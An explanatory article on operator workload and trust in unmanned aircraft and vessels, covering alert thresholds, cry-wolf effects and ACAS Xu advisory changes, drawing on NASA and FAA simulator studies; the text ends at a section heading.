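# Operator workload and trust in unmanned aircraft and vessels: how often the machine advises, how steadily it manoeuvres, and when people should intervene

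## What remote operators do, and how workload, trust and stability are measured

An unmanned aircraft or vessel has nobody on board steering it. An operator supervises it remotely, through displays and a communications link, while software does most of the steering. The software also produces advisories, which are messages that warn of a hazard, propose an action or ask for approval. The operator can follow an advisory, ignore it or override the machine. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined that choice in simulators for years, and regulators now write rules for it. The difficult cases are those in which advisories come often, change quickly or send the vehicle back and forth. An operator who stops following them may have too much to do, may distrust the system or may have good reason to reject the advice.

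### The remote pilot's desk and the ship's control room

A remote pilot works at a desk with screens, a mouse and a keyboard. *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2020) describes the station used in a NASA simulation of ACAS Xu, a standardised collision-avoidance system for large unmanned aircraft. One screen showed the mission checklist, a chat window and the aircraft's status. The other showed a map, the aircraft's controls and, in one version of the station, nearby traffic. Pilots kept a simulated MQ-9, a large military drone, on a preloaded route. They also spoke to an air traffic controller by radio, answered chat messages and dealt with system faults.

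Hobbs points out in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that a pilot at such a desk cannot hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire or feel turbulence. One remote pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues about a stuck throttle that was noticed only when the aircraft had climbed 300 ft past its commanded altitude. Delay adds to the difficulty. A command sent through a nearby ground antenna takes about a tenth of a second to reach the aircraft; over a satellite link, a second or more can pass before the pilot sees the response. The link can also drop out. Nearly all such aircraft therefore carry their own automation, which the pilot supervises.

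Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, use a model by Cummings and colleagues that divides the operator's work into three nested loops. The innermost is keeping the aircraft in stable flight, the next is navigating it, and the outermost is managing the mission and the sensors. One person can handle several vehicles only by staying mostly in the outermost loop, but an advisory to turn requires the operator to return to navigating.

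The equivalent at sea is the remote operations centre. Kongsberg (2022), a Norwegian maker of ship systems, lists the roles there as navigator, engineer and supervisor. Their workstations combine radar and electronic charts with controls for propulsion, ballast and deck machinery. At a centre in Horten, Norway, staff monitor the container ship Yara Birkeland and two cargo vessels, Marit and Therese. Kongsberg says they send out engineers when something fails and can take control of a ship if necessary. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes the first trial in which the centre supervised all three vessels at once.

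In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the master, or captain, keeps overall responsibility even when not on board. According to Leite Neves da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the Code says operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions and override them. They should also have ample time to build situational awareness, a working picture of the ship and its surroundings, before they take control. He sees a risk of a "capability gap", in which a person holds responsibility without the time, information or means to exercise it.

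### Who decides

An operator and an automated system can share decisions in three ways. Under *management by consent*, the system proposes an action and the operator decides whether to take it. In the most urgent moments of NASA's ACAS Xu simulation, for example, the control station filled in the new heading, but the pilot had to click "Send" before it took effect. Under *management by exception*, the system announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it. In the third arrangement, the system acts on its own while the operator monitors it and intervenes when necessary.

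A British railway system is a well-documented case of the third kind. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed signallers who work with Automated Route Setting, software that sets routes for timetabled trains. The software does not show which route it will set next, and signallers rely on experience to judge when to force or block a decision. They often intervene in this way but rarely switch the system off.

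Under management by consent, the operator must respond to every proposal, so the work increases with the number of proposals. Under management by exception, the system acts unless the operator vetoes the proposal, so an operator who agrees and one who is looking elsewhere produce the same result. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which people controlling several simulated vehicles performed better under consent than under either manual control or management by exception. That experiment used a target-finding task, so its result may not hold when the operator has five seconds to approve a turn.

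### From preventive alert to resolution advisory

A detect-and-avoid system stands in for the eyes of a pilot on board. It shows the remote pilot nearby traffic and how to keep clear of it. Monk, Keeler and colleagues (2020), in *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019) SC-228 WG 1.3 Results Outbrief*, give the sequence of alerts in ACAS Xu:

| Alert | What the pilot should do | Spoken message |
|---|---|---|
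| Preventive alert | Take no action yet; watch for the threat to grow | "Traffic, Monitor" |
| Corrective alert | Manoeuvre to stay well clear, after coordinating with air traffic control | "Traffic, Avoid" |
| Resolution advisory | Send the commanded manoeuvre within 5 seconds; notify air traffic control afterwards | "Climb", "Descend", "Turn Left" or "Turn Right" |

The advice becomes more prescriptive as an encounter develops. At the corrective stage, the pilot sees remain-well-clear guidance, usually coloured bands of headings or altitudes to avoid, and chooses a way around them. Smith (2023), writing about the helicopter version of the system, calls this guidance "suggestive" and the resolution advisory "directive". A resolution advisory gives a target heading, a climb or descent rate, or both, and the pilot must comply. If the target changes during the encounter, the pilot has 2.5 seconds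 to send each new target.

According to NASA, the first generation of the American standard gave a corrective alert up to 55 seconds before a predicted loss of separation and a warning alert, "Traffic, Maneuver Now", at 25 seconds. Sadler (2019) notes in *Automatic Execution of Collision Avoidance and Return to Course Analysis* that ACAS Xu has no warning alert, so its corrective alert leads straight to the resolution advisory.

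Pilots use the level of an alert to judge how much time they have. Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, compared two earlier NASA simulations, only one of which had a warning alert. In the simulation with the warning alert, pilots took 18 to 27 seconds on average, depending on the display, to send a manoeuvre after a corrective alert, and 8 to 10 seconds after a warning. They obtained the controller's clearance first in 65% of corrective cases and 23% of warning cases. A slow response to a corrective alert may therefore be intended, because the pilot is on the radio. Slow reactions accounted for 13% of the losses of separation that Fern attributed to pilots in this simulation, compared with roughly three quarters in the one without a warning alert. The displays also differed, so this drop cannot be attributed entirely to the warning alert. Earlier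 alert thresholds would give pilots more time but lead to more manoeuvres that prove unnecessary.

### What "well clear" means in numbers

American rules require every pilot to see and avoid other aircraft and to stay "well clear" of those with the right of way. A pilot on board judges that distance by eye. Software needs a definition, and Hardy, Jack and Hoffler, in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations*, state the one for en-route flight. Two aircraft have lost DAA well clear when three conditions hold at the same moment:

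- the projected horizontal miss distance is 4,000 ft or less;
- the vertical separation is 450 ft or less;
- modified tau, a measure of the time left, lies between 0 and 35 seconds.

The 4,000 ft is a forecast. The software calculates how close the two aircraft would pass if both held their present course and speed. A pilot can therefore meet this condition by turning to a heading that widens the projected gap, well before the aircraft have moved apart. The 450 ft is their current height difference, so an aircraft 500 ft above another is well clear by this definition even if it passes directly overhead.

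Modified tau starts from a simple idea, distance divided by closing speed, and corrects a weakness in it. Two aircraft flying close together on nearly parallel courses close so slowly that the simple quotient stays large, although a small turn by either would be dangerous. With *r* for the range in feet and *c* for the closing speed in feet per second, the corrected version is

modified tau = (*r*² − 4,000²) ÷ (*r* × *c*)

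The result reaches zero at a range of 4,000 ft instead of at contact. Two aircraft closing head-on at 300 knots reach the 35-second limit at a range of about 18,600 ft, or three nautical miles. At a closing speed of 50 knots, they reach it at about 5,700 ft.

This volume must be large enough that the unmanned aircraft does not trigger corrective commands from an airliner's collision-avoidance equipment, but small enough not to interfere with air traffic controllers. A loss of DAA well clear is therefore a breach of a safety margin. Many such losses are shallow and brief, so a simulation that reports only their number omits how close the aircraft came.

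### How busy is the operator?

The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Smith and colleagues used a seven-point scale to compare two layouts of the station. Pilots rated mental demand at 3.40 when the traffic had a separate screen and 2.87 when it shared the map with the controls. They rated frustration at 2.43 and 1.79 respectively. Each rating covered two flights of about 45 minutes, so researchers can use the ratings to compare layouts but not to measure workload during the half-minute when several turn commands arrived together.

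Secondary tasks measure workload closer to the moment it occurs. The experimenter gives the operator extra tasks, such as chat messages to answer when time allows, and treats late or missing answers as a sign that the operator has little spare capacity. The extra tasks also make a simulation more realistic. Fern warns that pilots in one test probably responded faster and better than they would in real operations, because they had no extra tasks or busy radio frequency and could ask a researcher in the next seat for clearance.

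Workload also depends on the display. Porat and colleagues asked five experienced operators to check the health readings of five drones against a paper list, one drone at a time. Each check took five minutes, and the operators could not imagine adding a sixth aircraft. When the screen showed all five drones together and marked abnormal values, a check took two minutes, and it still took two minutes with ten drones. The same five people tried each version in turn, so practice may explain part of the gain.

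A third measure is utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy with tasks that need a response. Six advisories in ten minutes, each needing 30 seconds to read, decide and answer, fill 180 of 600 seconds, which is a utilisation of 30%. This average doesn't show whether the advisories arrive close together. If four of the six arrive within one minute, they bring two minutes of work, so some of it has to wait.

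Low utilisation is also a problem, because an operator who has had nothing to do for an hour may have lost track of the situation and must work out what is happening just when an alert requires a decision. Porat and colleagues list lost situational awareness, fading skills and complacency among the known drawbacks of heavy automation. In the railway study, Balfe and colleagues had to create a category called "quiet time" for signallers who chatted, made tea or read a newspaper while the software ran the trains. Such a shift would score as comfortable on a workload questionnaire. The Code's provision of ample time to build situational awareness matters most for an operator who has been idle.

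### Trust, compliance and reliance

Much of the field follows a 2004 review by Lee and See, which treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust can't be observed directly so, as Balfe and colleagues note, researchers have to ask people to rate such things as the system's reliability, competence and predictability.

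Compliance and reliance are behaviours that an observer can count. A pilot complies by turning when the system advises a turn, and relies on the system when answering chat messages because the traffic display shows no alert. One can change without the other. Repeated false alarms may make a pilot slow to comply, while a single intruder that the system misses may make the pilot unwilling to look away from the display.

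Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, including the conditions in which it performs badly. Parasuraman and Riley introduced the usual terms for the two kinds of failure in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation that does not perform well enough to justify it, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Both terms imply a judgement about the automation's performance, which a record of the operator's actions does not contain. Balfe and colleagues, for instance, class the signallers' interventions as disuse, but a signaller who sets a route early because a colleague has telephoned about a broken-down train may be making good use of information that the software lacks. In the same study, understanding of the automation was a stronger element of trust than reliability, which is usually the strongest in laboratory work. If that holds for remote pilots, advice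 that keeps changing for no visible reason could reduce trust even when each version of it is correct.

The ACAS Xu simulation shows why an ignored advisory does not prove distrust. Sixteen pilots rated their trust in the accuracy of the traffic information at 4.40 out of 5. The same pilots followed first turn commands at a high rate but complied far less when the target heading changed during the turn (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu*). Monk and colleagues record the pilots' explanation: "Already headed that direction." The trust rating makes general distrust of the system an unlikely explanation, although pilots may still have doubted the turn commands, which the rating did not cover.

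A compliance rate alone does not show why an operator did not follow an advisory. An overloaded operator should respond more slowly and neglect other tasks when advisories come close together. An operator who distrusts the system would probably ignore necessary advisories as well as unnecessary ones, and rate the system poorly. If the operator skips only advisories that would change little, and separation does not suffer, sound judgement is the better explanation. The operator may also have missed the message, or may be following a controller's instruction that the software has not received.

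### Counting advisories and reversals

Advisory frequency is the number of new or changed advisories the operator receives per minute or per encounter. Manoeuvre stability is how consistently a vehicle, or the advice about it, keeps to one course of action. It is measured by changed commands, reversals of direction and extra distance travelled. In a hypothetical encounter that illustrates both, an aircraft is flying due east (heading 090°) when another aircraft approaches.

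| Time | What appears at the station | Target heading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | "Traffic, Avoid" | none |
| 20 s | "Turn Right" | 120° |
| 26 s | New target | 135° |
| 32 s | New target | 125° |
| 40 s | "Turn Left" | 080° |
| 60 s | Alert ends | none |

The first five lines are new or changed advisories. The end of the alert requires no action, so it is not counted. Advisory frequency is five per encounter and, since the encounter lasts a minute, five per minute. After the first turn command there are three changed commands and one reversal, from right to left at 40 seconds. The change from 135° to 125° is not a reversal. If the pilot takes three seconds to send the first command and the aircraft turns at 3° per second, the aircraft is passing 117° when the command changes and still has to turn right. If the planned leg was 6.0 nautical miles and the aircraft flew 6.3, the extra distance is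 0.3 nautical miles.

If the pilot sends the first command and ignores the rest, the advice is as unstable as before, but the aircraft makes one turn and holds it. Whether that is wise depends on why the advice changed to "Turn Left". If the other aircraft had turned, the pilot has ignored the most important command. If noise in the radar data caused the change, the steadier flight may be just as safe. Studies that count reversals should therefore also measure the separation between the aircraft.

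One of Hobbs's remote pilots had the same problem in service. When the radio link fails for longer than a set interval, an unmanned aircraft starts a pre-programmed procedure. Here, that meant turning for home. Because the link kept dropping and returning, the aircraft repeatedly turned back and then resumed its mission, burning fuel each time. The pilot stopped the reversals by setting the interval to just under the length of the mission. But if the link had failed and not recovered, the aircraft would have kept following its last command for most of the flight.

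## False and unneeded alerts

An alert threshold is how strong the evidence of danger must be to trigger an alert. With a lower threshold, the system catches more hazards and catches them earlier, but it also produces more false alerts. Setting the threshold involves the same kind of compromise as the pilot's choice of interval for the unreliable radio link.

### Why most alerts about rare hazards are false

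Signal detection theory separates two properties of an alerting system. Sensitivity is how well the system distinguishes hazards from harmless conditions, and the threshold determines whether it more often misses hazards or raises false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, whereas better sensors or predictions can reduce both. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible.

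When the hazard is rare, even a good detector with a low threshold gives mostly false alerts. Suppose a hazard is present in 1% of monitoring periods, and the system detects 95% of hazards but raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless periods. In 10,000 periods there are 100 hazards, and 95 of them trigger an alert. The 9,900 harmless periods produce 990 false alerts. Of the 1,085 alerts, 95 are true, or about 9%.

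With *p* for the share of periods that contain a hazard, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the calculation is

share of alerts that are true = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Researchers call this share the positive predictive value. The table shows how it changes when a designer raises the threshold of the same detector, assuming that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width in hazardous and harmless periods.

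| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Hazards missed, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 5 | 990 | 9% |
| 5% | 90% | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 73% | 27 | 99 | 42% |

The highest threshold removes nine tenths of the false alarms but misses 27 hazards instead of 5. More than half of the remaining alerts are still false.

The system's silence is much more reliable than its alerts. At the lowest threshold it is silent in 8,915 periods, and only five of those contain a hazard. An operator who knew these figures would rely almost completely on the silence and doubt each alert, but should still check every alert because 95 of the 100 hazards come with one. If a check takes 30 seconds, the operator spends nearly six minutes checking for each real hazard found. An operator with little else to do has time for this, but one who is also running a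 camera and a radio may not.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens had 32 people in one experiment and 24 in another fly a simulated drone. The participants, some of them licensed pilots, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an automated aid. The aid's false alarms were associated with poorer performance on the system-failure task, a sign of lower compliance with its alerts. Its misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks, presumably because participants who could not trust the aid to report every failure spent more time checking the systems themselves.

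*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007) reports a less clear separation between the two. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task, again with an aid that made errors. An aid prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and it harmed overall performance more, probably because people notice a false alarm more readily than a miss. If the result carries over to remote pilots, the false alarms from a low alert threshold will lead them to check the traffic display even when no alert is showing, leaving less time for everything else.

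The loss of compliance is known as the cry-wolf effect, in which people come to ignore alerts over time, including correct ones. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on sea mines in which the effect did not appear. Seventy people, mostly students, looked at sonar images of the seabed, supposedly from an unmanned submarine, and clicked on any mine they saw. In some blocks of trials, software drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine.

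The software was right in 83% of trials throughout, and its sensitivity stayed the same while its threshold changed. In one block of 100 trials, it gave 6 false alarms and missed 11 of the 50 mines; in another, it gave 12 false alarms and missed 5. Before each block, Knocton and colleagues told half of the participants the false-alarm rate and that a higher rate could mean the software found more mines. They did not give the other participants this information.

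The uninformed participants reported more mines when the software did, although the true number had not changed. The informed participants kept nearly the same standard of evidence in both blocks. They also trusted the software more, but they did not find mines any more accurately. Trust did not differ measurably between the two false-alarm rates in either group. Telling operators about the software's threshold may therefore stop them from copying its bias, but it may not make them more accurate.

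The aid brought little benefit. Participants were right in 70% of trials in their first block without it and 84% in their second, after practice. With the aid, they were right in 81% at the low false-alarm rate and 82% at the high one. They were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects with the high rate than in the second unaided block. However, the participants were novices, and Knocton and colleagues gave them no feedback during these blocks, so participants who did not discover that an alarm was false had little reason to doubt the next one.

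Wiczorek and Meyer varied the feedback given to 80 students in Tel Aviv, who judged whether products were faulty from the length of bars on a screen. Two aids advised whether to reject a product or let it pass. Both kinds of advice were right 90% of the time from one aid and 70% of the time from the other. They adjusted the task so that an unaided person's accuracy would fall between the two. Participants relied too little on the better aid, though feedback after each decision reduced this problem. They also followed the worse aid even though their own judgement was better, and feedback did not stop them. Trust in the aid was associated with reliance on it, but participants' confidence in their own ability was not. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people may treat the aid as a team member and share decisions with it, even when either the person or the aid should decide alone.

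In both experiments, half of the trials contained a target, so most alerts were true. The figures from the mine experiment imply that 87% of alerts were true at the low false-alarm rate and 79% at the high one. Neither experiment shows what people do when nine alerts in ten are false.

### Real traffic that needs no manoeuvre

A false alert reports a hazard that does not exist, for example when radar clutter is displayed as an aircraft. An unneeded alert concerns a real aircraft that would have passed safely without a manoeuvre. Better sensors and filtering can remove false alerts, but unneeded alerts are harder to remove because the software has to predict what the other aircraft will do, and nobody can be certain an alert was unneeded until that aircraft has passed.

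The difference also affects trust. A pilot who checks a false alert finds nothing, but an unneeded alert points to a real aircraft nearby, which the pilot may be glad to know about. Counting both as false alarms would make a detect-and-avoid system look worse than it seems to the people who use it.

Earlier alerts are more likely to prove unneeded because forecast errors grow with time. If an intruder (the other aircraft in an encounter) is flying at 250 knots, a 2° error in its measured track shifts its predicted position sideways by about 810 ft after 55 seconds and about 1,620 ft after 110 seconds. The horizontal limit for DAA well clear is 4,000 ft, so errors of this size can turn a safe pass into a predicted loss of separation, or hide a real one. An earlier alert also leaves more time for the intruder to turn away for reasons unrelated to the encounter.

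### What earlier and clearer alerts gain

NASA's simulations give a good idea of how much time a pilot needs. *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System's Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear* (Santiago and Mueller, 2015) describes two experiments with a total of 21 professional pilots of unmanned aircraft. In the first, the main alert came 80 or 110 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. Under the definition of well clear in use at the time, separation was lost 40 seconds before that point, so pilots had at most 40 or 70 seconds to act. Santiago and Mueller chose 110 seconds because air traffic controllers who were shown sample encounters would, on average, have warned a pilot at about that time.

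Some intruders appeared late, whatever the setting. In 18 encounters the alert came no more than 15 seconds before well clear would have been lost, and pilots prevented the loss in only two. Longer warnings made success far more likely, but beyond a certain point extra seconds brought no significant improvement. This is because pilots who succeeded took a median of 16 seconds to send a manoeuvre without the controller's clearance and 27 seconds with it, and the aircraft then needed time to turn. Santiago and Mueller concluded that a reasonable warning should be at least 40 seconds.

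In the second experiment, pilots spent much of the additional time on the radio. When the intruder was broadcasting its position, successful pilots sent their manoeuvres about 77 seconds before the closest point, whether or not they had obtained a clearance. Those with a clearance had received the alert an average of 102 seconds before that point, and those without one 91 seconds before. The pilots seem to have wanted to turn by a certain time, and to have called the controller first if they had time. An earlier alert may therefore help the controller, who otherwise has to deal with an unexpected turn, even if the distance between the aircraft stays the same.

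Extra time helps little if a pilot misjudges how much remains. In *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, Monk, Fern and colleagues tested whether an explicit warning would help. They divided 15 pilots into three groups. The first saw only a yellow caution, with no further signal when the situation became urgent. At that point, the second group heard "Maneuver Now", and the third heard the words and saw a red symbol. Each pilot flew four 45-minute flights, each with 15 encounters. The results below are for encounters in which the first alert came 25 seconds or less before the predicted loss of well clear.

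| What pilots received | Mean time to send a manoeuvre | Contacted the controller first | Lost well clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution only | 12.6 s | 76% | 47.1% |
| Caution and spoken warning | 8.9 s | 42% | 40.8% |
| Caution, spoken warning and red symbol | 8.1 s | 12% | 15.5% |

All three groups had the same amount of time, but the pilots with the full warning used it better, mainly because they turned first and called the controller afterwards. In the caution-only group, calling the controller when there was no time accounted for 39 of the 43 losses that Monk and colleagues attributed to pilots. The spoken warning alone made pilots almost as fast as the full warning did, but it prevented few losses. This was partly because two pilots, on one flight each, kept trying to avoid losses by climbing or descending in an aircraft that could manage only 1,000 ft per minute. Pilots also said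 they could miss a change in the spoken message while talking to the controller. When the first alert came 35 seconds or more before the predicted loss, the groups hardly differed.

Responding faster does not always prevent a loss of well clear. Fern describes a NASA test in which some intruders turned towards the unmanned aircraft within about 10 seconds of a loss of well clear. Pilots responded in 7.0 seconds on average with a warning alert and 11.6 seconds without one, yet they lost well clear in 99% of these encounters. The losses lasted 19 seconds with the warning and 22 seconds without it. When the same pilots had the full 55 seconds, they never lost well clear, although they had no other work to distract them. The simulation changed during the test, so Fern compares the averages without claiming statistical significance.

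These simulations measured how alerts help pilots but not how many unnecessary manoeuvres the alerts cause. Fern warns of such manoeuvres but does not count them. Monk and colleagues could not have counted them in their test of the red warning, because they scripted every encounter to end in a loss of well clear unless the pilot acted. A test can measure unnecessary manoeuvres only if it includes traffic that the pilot does not need to avoid.

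### Unexpected alerts

Pilots in these simulations knew that traffic was coming. In real operations, an encounter may interrupt hours of other work. Williams (2019) tried to reproduce such interruptions in *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display*, a study at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Thirty-two pilots of conventional aircraft, none of whom had flown a large drone, used the drone's camera to find and photograph forest fires. In about 45 minutes, they met five aircraft that triggered alerts. Three would pass safely without a manoeuvre, and two required one.

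For one of those two, Williams turned off the alert sound without telling the pilots. They lost well clear in about 66% of the silent encounters and 28% of those with sound. The mean response time, which usually included a call to the controller, was 39.9 seconds without sound and 21.0 seconds with it. In five silent encounters, the pilot never noticed the alert. All five happened at stations where the alert appeared only on the traffic display, which was above the camera screen.

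Half of the pilots had an additional text box closer to the camera picture, within their main field of view. This box cut the mean response time from about 52 seconds to 28 with the sound off, but made little difference with it on. Pilots whose display gave guidance on which headings and altitudes to avoid lost well clear in 31% of encounters, against 63% for those who saw only the traffic. With the sound off, the text box and guidance together gave the best result, with one of eight pilots losing well clear, compared with all eight of those who had neither.

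A slow or absent response to an alert is evidence of a cry-wolf effect only if the operator noticed the alert, and some pilots in the silent encounters did not.

Williams concluded that the alert timings in the American standard did not need to change for unexpected encounters, and recommended training pilots to turn immediately when a warning appears. The 28% loss rate with sound supports the training recommendation more strongly than the conclusion about timings. However, these pilots were new to the control station, and each faced only one manoeuvring encounter with sound.

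In a questionnaire afterwards, Williams asked 23 pilots to identify the alert symbols. Nine thought the two yellow symbols, for the preventive and corrective alerts, were the same. A pilot who confuses them may turn unnecessarily or delay a necessary turn.

### How loud should a preventive alert be?

The preventive alert applies to an aircraft that will pass between 450 and 700 ft above or below, close enough to matter if either aircraft changes height. By design, it usually concerns real traffic that needs no manoeuvre. FAA rules for flight decks reserve the caution level for conditions that call for a response, so showing a preventive alert in yellow, the caution colour, seems to overstate the need for one.

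*Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems* (Williams, Mofle and Choi, 2021) compared the preventive alert with a quieter version. Thirty-two pilots of large unmanned aircraft flew a similar fire-fighting mission. Half of them received the preventive alert as a yellow symbol with a spoken message and a line of text. The other half only saw the traffic symbol fill with white. Each pilot flew two 50-minute missions and had 18 encounters in total. In ten, the intruder kept its height and passed safely. In the other eight, it climbed or descended towards the drone and triggered an alert that required a manoeuvre.

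Five of the 32 pilots manoeuvred in response to a preventive alert, although they had learned in training that it required no action. Three had the loud version and two the quiet one, so there is no sign that the sound and colour were to blame. The NASA simulations left out this drawback, and Williams and colleagues did not measure it further. They removed all five pilots from the analysis of response times and losses of well clear because the alert was not meant to start a manoeuvre. That made the remaining comparison cleaner, but it reduced the most relevant evidence on unneeded manoeuvres to a count of five people, without the extra distance they flew or the effect on separation.

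The other 27 pilots lost well clear about as often with the loud version of the alert (7 of 100 manoeuvring encounters) as with the quiet one (6 of 111). When the situation changed straight to an urgent warning, the two groups' mean response times were equivalent to within three seconds, the margin the researchers had set in advance.

The quiet version left pilots less aware of the traffic. Williams and colleagues had asked them to call out each aircraft when they saw it on the display. In the manoeuvring encounters, pilots were more than two seconds late in 4% of cases with the loud alert and 24% with the quiet one. When the intruder simply flew past, they were late in about 6% and 35% of cases. Williams and colleagues see the results as preliminary support for the quiet version. The later alert was enough for these pilots, who had just practised the procedure and met traffic every five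 or six minutes. Pilots who have seen no traffic for several hours might need the earlier reminder more.

The experiment cannot show whether unneeded alerts produce a cry-wolf effect, because every pilot received the same proportion of them and there was no comparison group with a lower proportion. Two flights in one day may also be too little time for a pilot to learn to disregard a message.

### Cry wolf in air traffic control

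Air traffic controllers have for years used a conflict alert system that warns them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 of these alerts. They classed 45% as false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. If controllers had learned to ignore alerts, those at centres with more false ones should have responded more slowly and left more true alerts unanswered.

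Controllers at those centres left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that the controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. On this evidence, the unanswered alerts mostly reflected sound judgement rather than falling compliance.

The comparison is limited because control centres differ in traffic, airspace and working habits as well as in false alerts, and because radar tracks do not record what a controller thought. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that frequent false alerts generally make experienced people miss real danger.

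Several differences may explain why false alarms were more harmful in the laboratory. Dixon and Wickens's participants had other tasks to attend to and had used the aid only briefly. Controllers mainly watch the same traffic as the alert system, so an alert adds to their own judgement, and they can often assess it at a glance. Their training and the consequences of a mistake also give them strong reasons to check. In addition, more than half of the alerts in the field data were true, compared with 9% in the worked example.

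Remote pilots share some of these advantages, since they are trained and can compare an alert with the traffic display. But that display is their main source of information about other aircraft, and in the FAA simulations they spent most of their time looking at a different screen. A controller may have seen the conflict developing before the alert sounds, whereas a pilot who is photographing a fire may first learn of the other aircraft from the alert and has to judge the alert before it is too late to turn.

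## Repeated turn commands: sixteen remote pilots and ACAS Xu

Even after a pilot notices an alert and accepts it as real, the advice may change before the aircraft has finished its first turn. This happened repeatedly in NASA's June 2019 simulation of ACAS Xu, in which pilots followed first turn commands far more often than later ones. The pilots said they were already heading in the commanded direction, which fits the detailed results better than a loss of trust does.

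### How ACAS Xu chooses a turn

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, follows a long list of rules. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, assumes the pilot will react after five seconds, and picks a climb or descent. ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, uses a table of costs instead. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how designers produce the table and how the software uses it in flight.

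The table covers a grid of possible situations. For horizontal advice, each situation combines seven quantities: the intruder's range and bearing, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the advisory already in force. For each situation, the table lists a cost for every action the system could advise. A collision has a very large cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a smaller one.

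A computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment when no time is left and the aircraft either have or have not collided. One step earlier, the cost of an action is the average cost of the situations it could lead to, weighted by their probability, plus any penalty for the action itself. The computer then repeats the calculation for each earlier step. The probabilities allow for an intruder that accelerates at random and for a pilot whose response time varies.

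All of this takes place before the system flies. During an encounter, the remaining work is quick:

1. The tracker turns sensor readings into a set of possible situations, each with a weight for how likely it is.
2. The software looks up the cost of every action in each situation, and interpolates where a situation falls between grid points.
3. It averages the costs of each action, using the weights.
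4. It adds costs for matters that the table leaves out, such as a turn that conflicts with the one another aircraft's system has chosen.
5. It advises the action with the lowest total.

The software then starts again with fresh readings. In NASA's early tests, the target heading could change as often as once a second.

An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the choice can be. Suppose the software is comparing a gentle right turn with a sharp one, and the tracker cannot tell whether the intruder's path diverges slightly from the drone's or converges with it.

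| Action | Cost if paths diverge | Cost if paths converge | Average at 85% diverging | Average at 80% diverging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle right turn | 10 | 40 | 14.5 | 16.0 |
| Sharp right turn | 14 | 20 | 14.9 | 15.2 |

Shifting the weights by five percentage points is enough to change the advice from a gentle turn to a sharp one. If strengthening an advisory adds a one-point penalty, the sharp turn totals 16.2 at the 80% weighting, and the gentle turn stays in force. At 75%, the gentle turn totals 17.5 and the sharp turn 16.5, so the advice changes. The penalty filters out small fluctuations but also delays the response to a real change. Katz and colleagues do not list a penalty for weakening an advisory, and a system without one could weaken a turn every time the estimate improved slightly.

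In a system based on simple geometry, a tiny change in the estimate can cause a large change of heading. Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016), in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describe a much simpler system than ACAS Xu. It checks a fixed set of headings, keeps those that would give the required distance if the intruder held its course, and picks the one closest to the drone's desired heading.

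Such a system might have headings 10° apart and a required distance of 4,000 ft. Suppose the drone is flying north at 160 knots, and an intruder 3.6 nautical miles ahead is flying south at 140 knots. A 10° turn gives a miss distance of about 2,030 ft, which is too little. A 20° turn to either side gives about 4,050 ft, and the system picks the one to the right. Then the tracker revises the intruder's track from 180° to 179°. The 20° right turn now gives only about 3,880 ft, while a 20° left turn gives about 4,230 ft, so the one-degree correction makes the system reverse its advice. If a rule forbade the reversal, the target would move to 30° right.

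Headings closer together would make each jump smaller but more frequent. ACAS Xu weighs costs instead of applying a single threshold, so it should be less abrupt than this. But when two actions have nearly equal costs, sensor noise can still make it switch back and forth between them.

### Sixteen pilots and 207 encounters

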